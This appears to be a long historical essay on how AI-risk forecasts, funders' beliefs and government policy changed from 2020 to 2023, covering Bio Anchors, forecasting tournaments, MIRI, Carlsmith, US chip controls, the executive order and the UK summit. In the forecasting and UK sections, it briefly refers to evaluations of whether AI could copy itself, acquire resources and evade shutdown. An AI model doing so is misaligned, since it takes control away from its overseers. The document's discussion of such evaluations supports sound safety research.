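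Cotra's median moved by ten years, a large change for a forecast, but this had little effect on budgets, staffing or stated plans. She said she was unsure how much changes within this range mattered to decisions. In theory she should have favoured moving money to AI from causes such as biosecurity, but Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI and lacked people to find and evaluate grants. She expected the main change in her own behaviour to be expressing more urgency when recruiting. She was also considering whether researchers could make very fast progress on alignment shortly before dangerous systems arrive, with the help of more limited ones.

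### Davidson's model

The argument about feedback owed much to Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, he examined how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them (Open Philanthropy's list of staff writings, October 2024). Cotra's original calculation extended past trends in hardware and algorithms. Davidson instead made the rate of progress depend on the amount of research done, including research by AI systems. As AI automates more tasks, research speeds up, and AI then automates the remaining tasks sooner. According to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), adding this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

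Davidson's report came out in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT, but someone who did much of the engineering for its model says it was essentially final well before the launch. By this account, Davidson had the basic model and argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and spent the following year adding features, answering feedback and testing the results. The engineer said this years later and in defence of the project, but Cotra's update of August 2022 supports the chronology, because in it she thanks Davidson for research on the subject. *Ajeya Cotra*, an index of posts on Scott Alexander's blog, also quotes Alexander as saying that she moved to 2040 partly because Davidson's work had convinced her.

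Open Philanthropy's large investigations commonly took more than a year and ended with a long round of expert review. One defender of the organisation argued that even a cynic should not suspect the report's timing, because a large, dysfunctional bureaucracy could not notice a change in public mood, reverse its communications policy and polish a report of this size in two months. ChatGPT may still have affected how many people read the report and how seriously they took it.

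### Where the forecasts went wrong

The reports correctly predicted much of what happened after 2020. Alexander found that Cotra and Davidson came close on how fast spending would grow and computation would get cheaper. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, did much worse on spending. In 2022, with two more years of evidence than Cotra, they expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030.

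The reports' largest error concerned algorithms. They implied that effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it) would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. Alexander, using a 2025 assessment by John Crox and data from the research group Epoch, put the growth at a factor of 10.7 a year. Over five years, the forecast rate compounds to a factor of about 600 and the measured rate to about 140,000.

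Cotra had written in 2020 that this was the component she had spent the least time thinking about. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match an older system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers could aim directly at the narrow benchmarks in such studies. Later work showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard problems at the frontier than on easy ones like matching an older image recognition system.

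Another month of reading in 2020 would probably not have given Cotra the right number, because nobody had yet measured it for frontier systems, but it could have shown how much depended on that number. Marius Hobbhahn, who later ran the evaluation group Apollo Research, argued in a review that Cotra had made the model overconfident by entering key quantities as single values instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as those now typical. Using ranges might have left the median near 2050 while raising the chance of a much earlier date, and funders of precautionary work care most about the early dates.

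### Did the reports control Open Philanthropy's money?

In December 2025 Yudkowsky asked people to contradict his view of this period. He thought that Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism had been badly wrong about AI, that their beliefs "were in control of funding", and that Open Philanthropy had promoted those beliefs over better ones. His examples were Cotra's median of about 30 years and a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%.

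His most direct evidence is his recollection of an in-person conversation in which Open Philanthropy staff told him that the two reports represented the organisation's thinking, and that this kind of worldview would determine MIRI's chances of funding. He added that his long rebuttal of Cotra's method had roughly no effect on the organisation, as he had predicted. A commenter also cited Open Philanthropy's write-up of an early grant to MIRI. According to the write-up, the organisation considered between $500,000 and $1.5 million and chose the smaller sum because of the signal a larger one would send. That is evidence of caution about MIRI's reputation, which may have had nothing to do with timelines.

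Yudkowsky also said he wanted proof that people with shorter timelines and greater fear of disaster had controlled substantial funding or publicity before ChatGPT. He said in advance that neither tolerance of dissent inside the organisation nor public statements conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 would change his mind.

Several people with some knowledge of Open Philanthropy answered him. One had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell led and Open Philanthropy funded. He agreed that a 30-year median and a 10% risk of ruin fairly summarised the funder's beliefs around 2020, but thought they had made little difference to grants for technical research. He said grant-makers prefer to plan for early and dangerous AI even if they consider it unlikely, because their work is more likely to matter in that case. He also remembered someone at Open Philanthropy declining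 to give him an opinion because grantees might adapt their views to it, which would be odd for a funder trying to impose its forecast.

Another respondent went further and said that most AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than the reports' headline figures. He cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement that the 10% chance within 20 years was important to the priority he gave AI. He argued that a funder who simply assumed AI was more than 30 years away and unlikely to cause ruin would have made very different grants. He admitted that this was his impression and that he had no good way to measure it. He also said that most staff working on these grants put the risk of an AI takeover higher than Carlsmith did.

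Karnofsky's statement is the strongest evidence on either side, because he published it while making the decision it describes. It shows that a less-than-even chance of early AI had helped determine the budget four years before Cotra's report. It can't show which proposals Open Philanthropy rejected in 2021, or whether applicants toned down their views to please it. Yudkowsky's recollection bears on those questions, but he did not name the staff or quote their words. Open Philanthropy's 2024 statement that it had no institutional view on AI settles little, since staff can disagree in print while grant decisions still follow one outlook.

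The two sides also ended up arguing about different things. When the respondent asked whether evidence of grants aimed at early AI would matter, Yudkowsky replied that a funder who treats disaster as a remote possibility attracts papers that do more harm than good, whatever timelines it assumes. That complaint is about the quality of the work, so a list of grants sorted by assumed timelines could not answer it. Answering it would require comparing successful and rejected applications, along with the reasons staff gave at the time.

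On the available evidence, the reports probably did not determine total spending on AI safety, which Karnofsky's earlier judgment and a shortage of grant-makers explain better. They may have influenced which researchers and arguments seemed respectable, and one respondent agreed that parts of the community had deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy's opinions. Yudkowsky doubts that its caution ever helped MIRI get a hearing, and thinks only ChatGPT "broke the logjam".

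## Late 2022 and 2023: beliefs before and after ChatGPT and GPT-4

By late 2022, the main arguments for expecting dangerous AI were already public. Bostrom's book had been out for eight years and Cotra's forecast for two. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on 30 November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Around those dates, the Forecasting Research Institute happened to run two experiments in which people who disagreed about AI argued with one another for weeks or months. The first ended a month before ChatGPT's release, so it shows how far argument alone could change people's minds.

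### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and related dangers. They estimated the chances of global catastrophe and human extinction, discussed their reasons in teams, and revised their estimates over four stages. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so the institute wanted to know whether these two skills could be early signs of a reliable forecaster.

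Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 (the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years) at 12%, and the chance of extinction from AI at 3%. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. They say this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners, but less so if people look for confirmation of their existing beliefs when nobody will soon prove them wrong. As support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

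The format may also have been a poor test of argument. One participant recalled that feedback from others usually took more than a week, and felt little connection to a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Scott Alexander later suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. One participant who took AI seriously had spent so long on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people disagreed, and he wrote that he was "unprepared to explain why I thought AI was underhyped in 2022".

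The exact percentages may also be unreliable. In a related survey of the public, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised the staff, but expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject.

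The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the superforecasters and the experts about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress on at least one question. The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

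### A second attempt, with GPT-4 in the news

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and much more support. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the method in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven people from AI safety and related research whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested some of the worried participants.

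The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on AI and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise each other's view before looking for sources of disagreement. By the end, each group could state the other's arguments well.

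The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Most of this small convergence came from the worried group, where six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. Three of the six attributed their change to the response of policymakers and the public. One of these three had gone from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown of AI research now seemed more likely. Only one of the six gave a reason that sounds like the result of study, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. Participants therefore credited outside events with much of the movement, even though the experiment was designed to test the effect of argument.

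The other purpose was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, turned 33 of them into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and studied four in more depth. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and what their estimate of the risk would then be. Rosenberg and colleagues used those two numbers and the original forecast to calculate the risk estimate if the answer were "no". The table gives median answers for six questions.

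| Question, to be settled by about 2030 | Worried group: chance of yes | Worried group: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
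| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Experts accept an in-principle solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The first question was one of the best at reducing disagreement between the groups, but learning its answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics gave little weight to chains of theoretical argument, but a demonstration of dangerous abilities would have raised their median estimate tenfold, to 1%.

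Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because such a change would signal important new information, though deference to respected peers could also explain it. Karnofsky had reasoned similarly when he changed his mind because of how AI researchers received *Superintelligence*. This finding may also help explain why the warnings from Hinton and Bengio mattered in 2023.

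Readers disagreed about what the failure to converge implies about the arguments for AI risk. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader suggested that people worried about AI need long arguments because they predict a break with history, while sceptics can just point out that nothing of the kind has happened before. Another agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. He thought that an argument's failure to move smart people chosen for their record of good predictions by more than a little is strong evidence that it isn't good enough.

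That inference is weaker because the institute recruited people who were firm in their disagreement. A funder undecided between two plans may be easier to persuade. The participants were also arguing over existing ideas, so their stubbornness is weak evidence of what effect new research might have had.

### Researchers' forecasts

Surveys of machine learning researchers show a much larger change over the same period. AI Impacts, the research group led by Katja Grace, has repeatedly asked them when they expect high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The group asks respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.

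In 2016, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061. That date was 2060 in the summer 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, and 2047 in the October 2023 survey, which had 2,778. It moved only one year earlier in the six years to 2022, a period that included the scaling laws and GPT-3, then thirteen years earlier in about fifteen months.

ChatGPT's release was the most obvious change between the last two surveys, but GPT-4 had also come out, Hinton and others had issued public warnings, and governments had begun to discuss AI risk. AI Impacts had also widened its sample from authors at two leading conferences to authors at six leading conferences and journals. The results don't show how much each of these changes affected the answers. They also don't show how any one researcher's view developed, because each survey reached different people.

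The dates also depend heavily on the wording. When AI Impacts asked about machines that could do every occupation, instead of every task, the 2023 respondents didn't give a 50% chance until 2116, although the two questions describe nearly the same achievement. The date for occupations was still earlier than in the 2022 survey, which put it at 2164, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than any particular year. These are also the beliefs of researchers in general, most of whom don't control an AI safety budget.

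### Why MIRI turned to politics

MIRI changed its beliefs and its plans. In its January 2024 update, MIRI set out three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, explaining the danger to a broad audience, and research, which would probably get a lower priority than the other two.

In the update, MIRI gives the loss of hope in alignment research and "the moderate success of our communications efforts" as the two causes. In the opening summary, it instead writes that ChatGPT seemed to have widened what people were willing to discuss. MIRI therefore credits the change in public mood to both ChatGPT and its own communications work.

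MIRI was pessimistic about research well before it turned to politics in 2023. It had given up on its main research push by December 2020, and in late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, continuing some research on a smaller scale and writing up its views. It still placed much more hope in a technical solution than in an international halt, because the obstacles to a halt seemed so great. Pessimism about research therefore explains why MIRI dropped its old plan, but the public response best explains why it then chose politics.

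Other people's reactions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 surprised MIRI more than the models themselves did. MIRI already expected advanced AI fairly soon, and the models made only some of its staff more pessimistic. But when its chief executive attended a US Senate forum on AI in 2023, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking all the attendees for their "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI leads to disaster. MIRI wrote that it would not have predicted this level of interest at the start of the year.

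Some readers thought MIRI had given up on research too easily. One commenter estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their lack of success was weak evidence that the problem would stay unsolved. Physicists, for example, had spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein dropped the idea of absolute rest. A defender of MIRI's position conceded that the case for government intervention would be much weaker without the premise that alignment research would be too slow. The new plan therefore depended on a judgment about research that MIRI had formed well before ChatGPT.

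### What individuals said had changed

In an EA Forum thread, people described how their views on AI safety had changed during 2023. Two of the replies are detailed enough to sort by cause. That is far too few to represent the field, but the two agree on several points.

The first respondent had lowered his estimate of the chance of disaster from about 30% to about 25%, mainly because GPT-4 had led governments to take AI seriously. He called this a double surprise, because GPT-4 had evidently surprised governments but had barely surprised him. The only new ability he hadn't expected was its handling of images as well as text. His timelines had not changed. He had become more worried about misuse over the next five years and less worried about models developing goals of their own during training.

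The second respondent also thought disaster had become less likely, though shorter timelines partly offset this. He no longer feared that people in AI safety were "cranks", since Hinton and Bengio now shared some of their concerns. He was more optimistic about policy and evaluations of dangerous abilities because governments and companies had turned out to be open to them.

Outside events had changed how feasible politics looked to him, while research and argument had changed his mind on narrower questions. New results on finding meaningful patterns inside neural networks had made him more hopeful about that work. He had also been about 90% in favour of a six-month pause in AI development, mostly to wake people up. A series of forum posts debating a pause persuaded him that campaigners could not control when one began, and that a badly timed pause might shrink the lead of the most advanced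 companies and leave less time for safety work at the critical stage. He still wanted a pause to be among the options people discussed.

### Should they have changed their minds earlier?

In 2023 Joe Carlsmith, who wrote Open Philanthropy's report on power-seeking AI, described a pattern he had seen in himself and others. When a new model comes out that is better than the last one, people who had not been worried become worried. Carlsmith argued that this makes sense only if the model surprised them, because if they had expected it, they should have been worried already.

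Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of seeing a striking AI system within two years. They would put the risk of disaster at 10% if they saw one and 2% if they didn't. To be consistent, their estimate today must be the average of those two figures, weighted by how likely each case is, which is 6%. Even if they would see no risk without the system, today's estimate must be at least 5%, because the first case alone contributes half of 10%.

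By the same calculation, a consistent forecaster can give at most a 50% chance that their estimate will later double, and at most a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. Someone who put the risk at 1% before GPT-4 and 10% afterwards was consistent only if they had thought beforehand that there was at most a 10% chance of experiencing anything that alarming.

Carlsmith applied this to himself. His 2021 report put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. These numbers imply that, if such AI existed, he would on average be about 92% confident that things would turn out fine. Soon after publishing the report, he realised that he would be much more frightened than that, and he more than doubled his estimate of the risk. He attributed the original estimate to having accepted the argument intellectually without the danger feeling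 real to him. When he later tried the new models, he still felt surprised, although they were roughly what he had expected.

Carlsmith accepted that people can sometimes predict the direction of their next update. He gave the example of a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is deadly, which makes the chance of dying 8%. If a sign a mile downstream would rule out a waterfall, the passengers will probably see no sign there and raise their estimate to 10%. People who think AI will probably arrive and probably be safe may likewise expect to become somewhat more worried, but not several times more. Carlsmith also said that people whose old number was simply wrong should admit it rather than cling to the number for the sake of consistency.

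*Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a forum post from October 2023, forecast a year of developments and recorded how much each surprise should change the author's views. The author gave a 70% chance to major moves on AI by the US government by the end of 2024, but thought news about regulation was unlikely to change their view of the overall risk much. In the comments, a reader pointed to a paper arguing that knowledge of laboratory procedures is not the main obstacle to biological attacks, and the author became much less certain that language models would remove the main barriers to such attacks.

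One reply to Carlsmith is that the models really were a surprise. Someone who thought a system like GPT-4 had only a 5% chance of appearing by 2023, and who would put the risk at 10% after seeing it, needed an earlier estimate of just 0.5% to be consistent. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay recalled that even well-informed people had reasons to expect a slowdown. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate a single run would have cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so some people concluded that the trend had to break and that progress would stall. Computation had actually been growing more slowly, and it produced larger improvements than the early scaling laws implied. This reply defends people who expected a slowdown at the time, but not those who had accepted that scaling would continue.

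Another reply is that the releases gave evidence of how senators, newspapers and senior AI researchers would react to a chatbot, which nobody could work out from a loss curve. Three of the eleven worried participants in the institute's second experiment gave such reactions as a reason for their updates, and so did the first forum respondent and MIRI. Carlsmith answers that people could have imagined these reactions in advance too. A few years earlier, he and a colleague had included a "wake-up" point, when the world would start to take AI seriously, in a simple model of AI timelines. Still, MIRI says that it had not expected the response it got, and the change from 60% to 30% suggests that at least one other well-informed person had not expected it either. This reply explains why some people became less worried much better than it explains why others became more worried.

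Carlsmith's argument is about beliefs, though, and someone with the right beliefs may still have to wait to act on them. An institute that expected politicians to become interested in AI eventually could have written its proposals in 2021, but it would have had trouble getting meetings about them before 2023. It could have prepared early, but MIRI was still searching for a plan in those years.

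## 2022–2023: governments take up AI risk, and where their policies came from

By the end of 2023, governments had done more about AI than most people working on its risks had expected a few years earlier. The United States had restricted China's access to AI chips and told companies to report their largest training runs. Britain had held an international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test models. The chip restrictions came almost eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have caused them. The other measures came about eleven months after the release.

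### Kingdon's model of policy change

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why governments take up an idea at one time and not another. As Cairney and Jones (2016) explain in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, he argued that policymaking has three separate "streams". In the problem stream, issues compete for policymakers' attention, which few get and none keeps for long. In the policy stream, specialists propose, criticise and revise solutions, often for years, until other specialists find them acceptable. The politics stream determines whether people in power have the motive and opportunity to act, and it changes with the public mood, interest-group pressure and elections. Kingdon argued that policy changes markedly only when all three streams come together during a brief "policy window".

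Attention shifts faster than anyone can work out a good solution, so people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs prepare solutions in advance and look for a problem to attach them to. He compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave" because they can use a surge of attention but can't create one. The trigger for a new policy therefore usually comes from the problem and politics streams, and its content from the policy stream. But Cairney and Jones note that attention can also turn to a problem because a well-developed solution seems to exist, so research can sometimes help open a policy window.

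In 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, who directed Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, opened *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* with a case of this kind. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force, for which Ash Carter and others wrote a report on who would control them. Carter briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar and helped draft the law they introduced later that year, which funded the dismantling of arsenals in former Soviet states. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. The Soviet collapse prompted the law and the study supplied much of its content, although the senators' staff were already working on a similar scheme. The foundations funded the study after they saw the danger, so research that begins in response to an event can sometimes finish in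 time to shape policy.

Kingdon's model is easy to apply too loosely, because almost any law looks in hindsight like a meeting of three streams. Critics complain that many studies never define or measure the model's main concepts, according to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. Evidence can contradict only one part of the model, the claim that specialists work out a solution well before politicians want it. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who built on Kingdon's work, found that some large changes skip this slow preparation, especially when they start in an institution that isn't committed to the existing policy.

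### The chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. *A Seismic Shift*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, called this "the most expansive export control action in decades". The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) gives a detailed account of the restrictions' origins, drawing on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials.

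Part of the plan came from desk research. At the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and others wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended export controls in a 2021 report.

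The legal method came from earlier restrictions on the Chinese firm Huawei. In 2019 the first Trump administration barred companies from selling American technology to Huawei without a licence. Many companies kept selling to it, arguing that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. The administration responded in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made anywhere if their production used American technology. Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission, told The Wire China that analysts had found a chokepoint in the supply chain and that the Trump administration had shown the government had the tools to use it.

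By 2021 Buchanan, Chhabra, Khan, McGuire and CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had all joined the Biden administration. Officials were told to work on controls for chipmaking equipment as early as the presidential transition. With the support of Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, the group extended the plan to AI chips. Biden had approved it by early 2022.

Two events then affected the timing of the controls. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. On 2 August, Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile launches and military exercises around the island. A former official said this created an "enabling environment" and made work already under way more urgent, but that the controls were not a direct response to it. Later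 that month the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its two best AI chips to China.

The order of events supports the official's account. Two people recall Sullivan asking at a Christmas party in 2021 why the United States shouldn't do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. That was eight months before Pelosi's trip, so the Taiwan crisis could have brought the rule forward by a few months at most. The change of government in January 2021 mattered more, because it put people who had written the proposals in a position to carry them out. This closely matches Kingdon's model, in which solutions are ready before the politics changes.

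The controls were the clearest case in these years of desk research becoming government policy, but it is less clear that they belong to AI safety strategy. Open Philanthropy had funded CSET since its founding, and Muehlhauser, who oversaw the grants, listed Khan's analysis of the chip supply chain in a 2020 post among the work he had found helpful. The officials' stated aim, however, was to keep ahead of China. Sullivan said in September 2022 that the United States had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible". Muehlhauser saw both pros and cons in the controls when he discussed them in April 2023. DeepSeek's releases in 2025 reopened the argument over whether the controls worked.

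### The reporting threshold in the executive order

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, how they were protecting it from theft, and what their safety tests had found. The threshold was about 300 times the computation OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and, by outside estimates, about five times what it had used for GPT-4. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

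A threshold based on training computation is attractive to regulators because a company knows before training how much computation it will use, whereas nobody knows in advance what the model will be able to do. Such a threshold makes sense only if more computation generally produces a more capable model, which the scaling research of 2020 had given people reason to believe. Its weakness is that algorithms keep improving, so each year developers can build more capable models without crossing a fixed threshold.

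Researchers had been developing the idea for several years. Buchanan argued in *The AI Triad* (2020), written at CSET, that policymakers should think of AI as a product of algorithms, data and computing power, and that computing power is the easiest to control because it depends on physical chips. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure AI systems. In March 2023, Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors could use records kept on chips to check whether a company had done a large training run. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, many of them connected with GovAI, recommended registration and reporting for the most capable models. Also in 2023, people writing about slowing AI down used 10²⁶ operations as an example of a limit.

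The people overlapped as well. Buchanan was by then the White House special adviser on AI. Matheny had left the government in 2022 to run RAND, a large policy research organisation. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role in drafting the reporting requirements. It cited a recording of an internal RAND meeting and a researcher who knew how the order was drafted. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year.

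No single event prompted the order. The White House called in the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on 4 May, seven weeks after GPT-4's release, and obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies in July. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen AI-generated images of himself and his dog, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is an AI had given him more to worry about. The film is weak evidence of what led to the order, because it reached cinemas in July, when the White House had already been working on AI for months.

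Without the earlier research, the government would probably still have issued an order on AI in 2023, because ChatGPT had made the subject hard to ignore and much of the order dealt with fraud, discrimination and jobs. But the order would have been much less likely to include a compute threshold. The research influenced only a few paragraphs of a very long order, which the next president revoked in January 2025.

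### The UK summit and the AI Safety Institute

Britain's policy changed faster. On 29 March 2023, the government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law for the time being. In April it announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and on 7 June he announced a summit on AI safety. On 1 November, at Bletchley Park, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm from the most capable models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models and does safety research.

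Two years before the institute, Whittlestone and Clark's paper had set out much the same purpose. In June 2023 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank run by the former prime minister, also called for a national AI safety laboratory, to be named Sentinel. The testing methods came more from practice than from either proposal. The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, had tested GPT-4 before its release to see whether it could copy itself and acquire resources, and the taskforce recruited the same testers as partners.

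The people who led the taskforce and the institute came from outside the civil service. Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, was a technology investor. In April he had published an essay in the *Financial Times*, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, and Sunak appointed him two months later. Jade Leung, who became the institute's chief technology officer, had worked at GovAI and then on governance at OpenAI.

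The summit is harder to trace to earlier research. Researchers had discussed international agreements on AI for years, but *List of lists of government AI policy ideas*, last updated on 10 July 2023, a month after Sunak announced the summit, still described them as "particularly important and neglected". The summit therefore fits Kingdon's model less well than the chip controls do, because the British government decided to hold it and then worked out its purpose over the following five months. That order would be less surprising under Baumgartner and Jones's model, since Britain had no existing policy on extreme AI risk to defend.

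### Open letters or product releases?

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should give the danger of human extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. More than three years later, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) singled out this statement as striking.

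Without the products, the letters would probably have had much less effect. The institute's 2015 letter, published after the Puerto Rico conference, helped change Karnofsky's mind, but no government called a summit. The 2023 letter used GPT-4 as its reference point, so nobody could have written it in the same form a year earlier. One researcher at OpenAI has suggested that how seriously people take AI risk is proportional to how seriously they take very capable AI. If that is right, politicians were not going to listen until they had seen a machine do something impressive.

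But the products did not determine which risks politicians worried about. For the first few months after ChatGPT's release, much of the public discussion concerned cheating in schools, false information and jobs. When the British government published its white paper two weeks after GPT-4's release, it had seen both products and still planned to do little. Ten weeks later Sunak announced the summit. The extinction statement and Hinton's resignation from Google to speak freely both came during those ten weeks, while GPT-4 and the pause letter were already public when they began. This timing suggests that the statement and the resignation helped change the government's position, but it is not conclusive, because officials had drafted most of the white paper before they could have used GPT-4 or read the pause letter.

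There is also some direct evidence that politicians read the letters. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI law wrote that they disagreed with some of the pause letter's more alarming claims but agreed with its core message. They asked Biden and the president of the European Commission to call a world summit on AI. Soon after the extinction statement came out, Sunak said publicly that his government was looking at it carefully, and he announced his own summit the following week. But he had already met the three chief executives to discuss the risks before the statement appeared.

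In Kingdon's terms, the products put AI on the list of problems that needed attention, and the letters made it politically safe to name human extinction as one of them. The letters probably mattered more in Britain than in the United States. The US government had summoned the companies before the extinction statement came out, and its executive order devoted much more space to ordinary harms than to catastrophic ones.

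### One funder at three dates

Muehlhauser's public statements show how one grant-maker's views on policy developed. In 2020 he wrote that it was hard to know which "intermediate goals", such as particular laws, would improve the outcome of transformative AI. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe or shift development to countries with weaker safety standards. Faster progress might make the world richer and more cooperative, or leave less time to solve safety problems. Open Philanthropy had no list of policies it wanted, because its expectations kept changing as it learned more.

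He called this "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether success would be good or bad, and used an example to show how much it can raise the cost of a grant's benefits. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If it instead does 100 units of harm in half of the cases where it would have achieved nothing, the expected benefit falls to 10 units, at $100,000 each. Open Philanthropy therefore paid mainly for research into which goals were worth pursuing, for training people, and for advice to governments from groups like CSET.

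The question was still open two years later. In October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, the research group Rethink Priorities sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people with knowledge of the field. It asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, and 107 people replied. The survey's introduction cited Muehlhauser and described limited strategic clarity as a key bottleneck.

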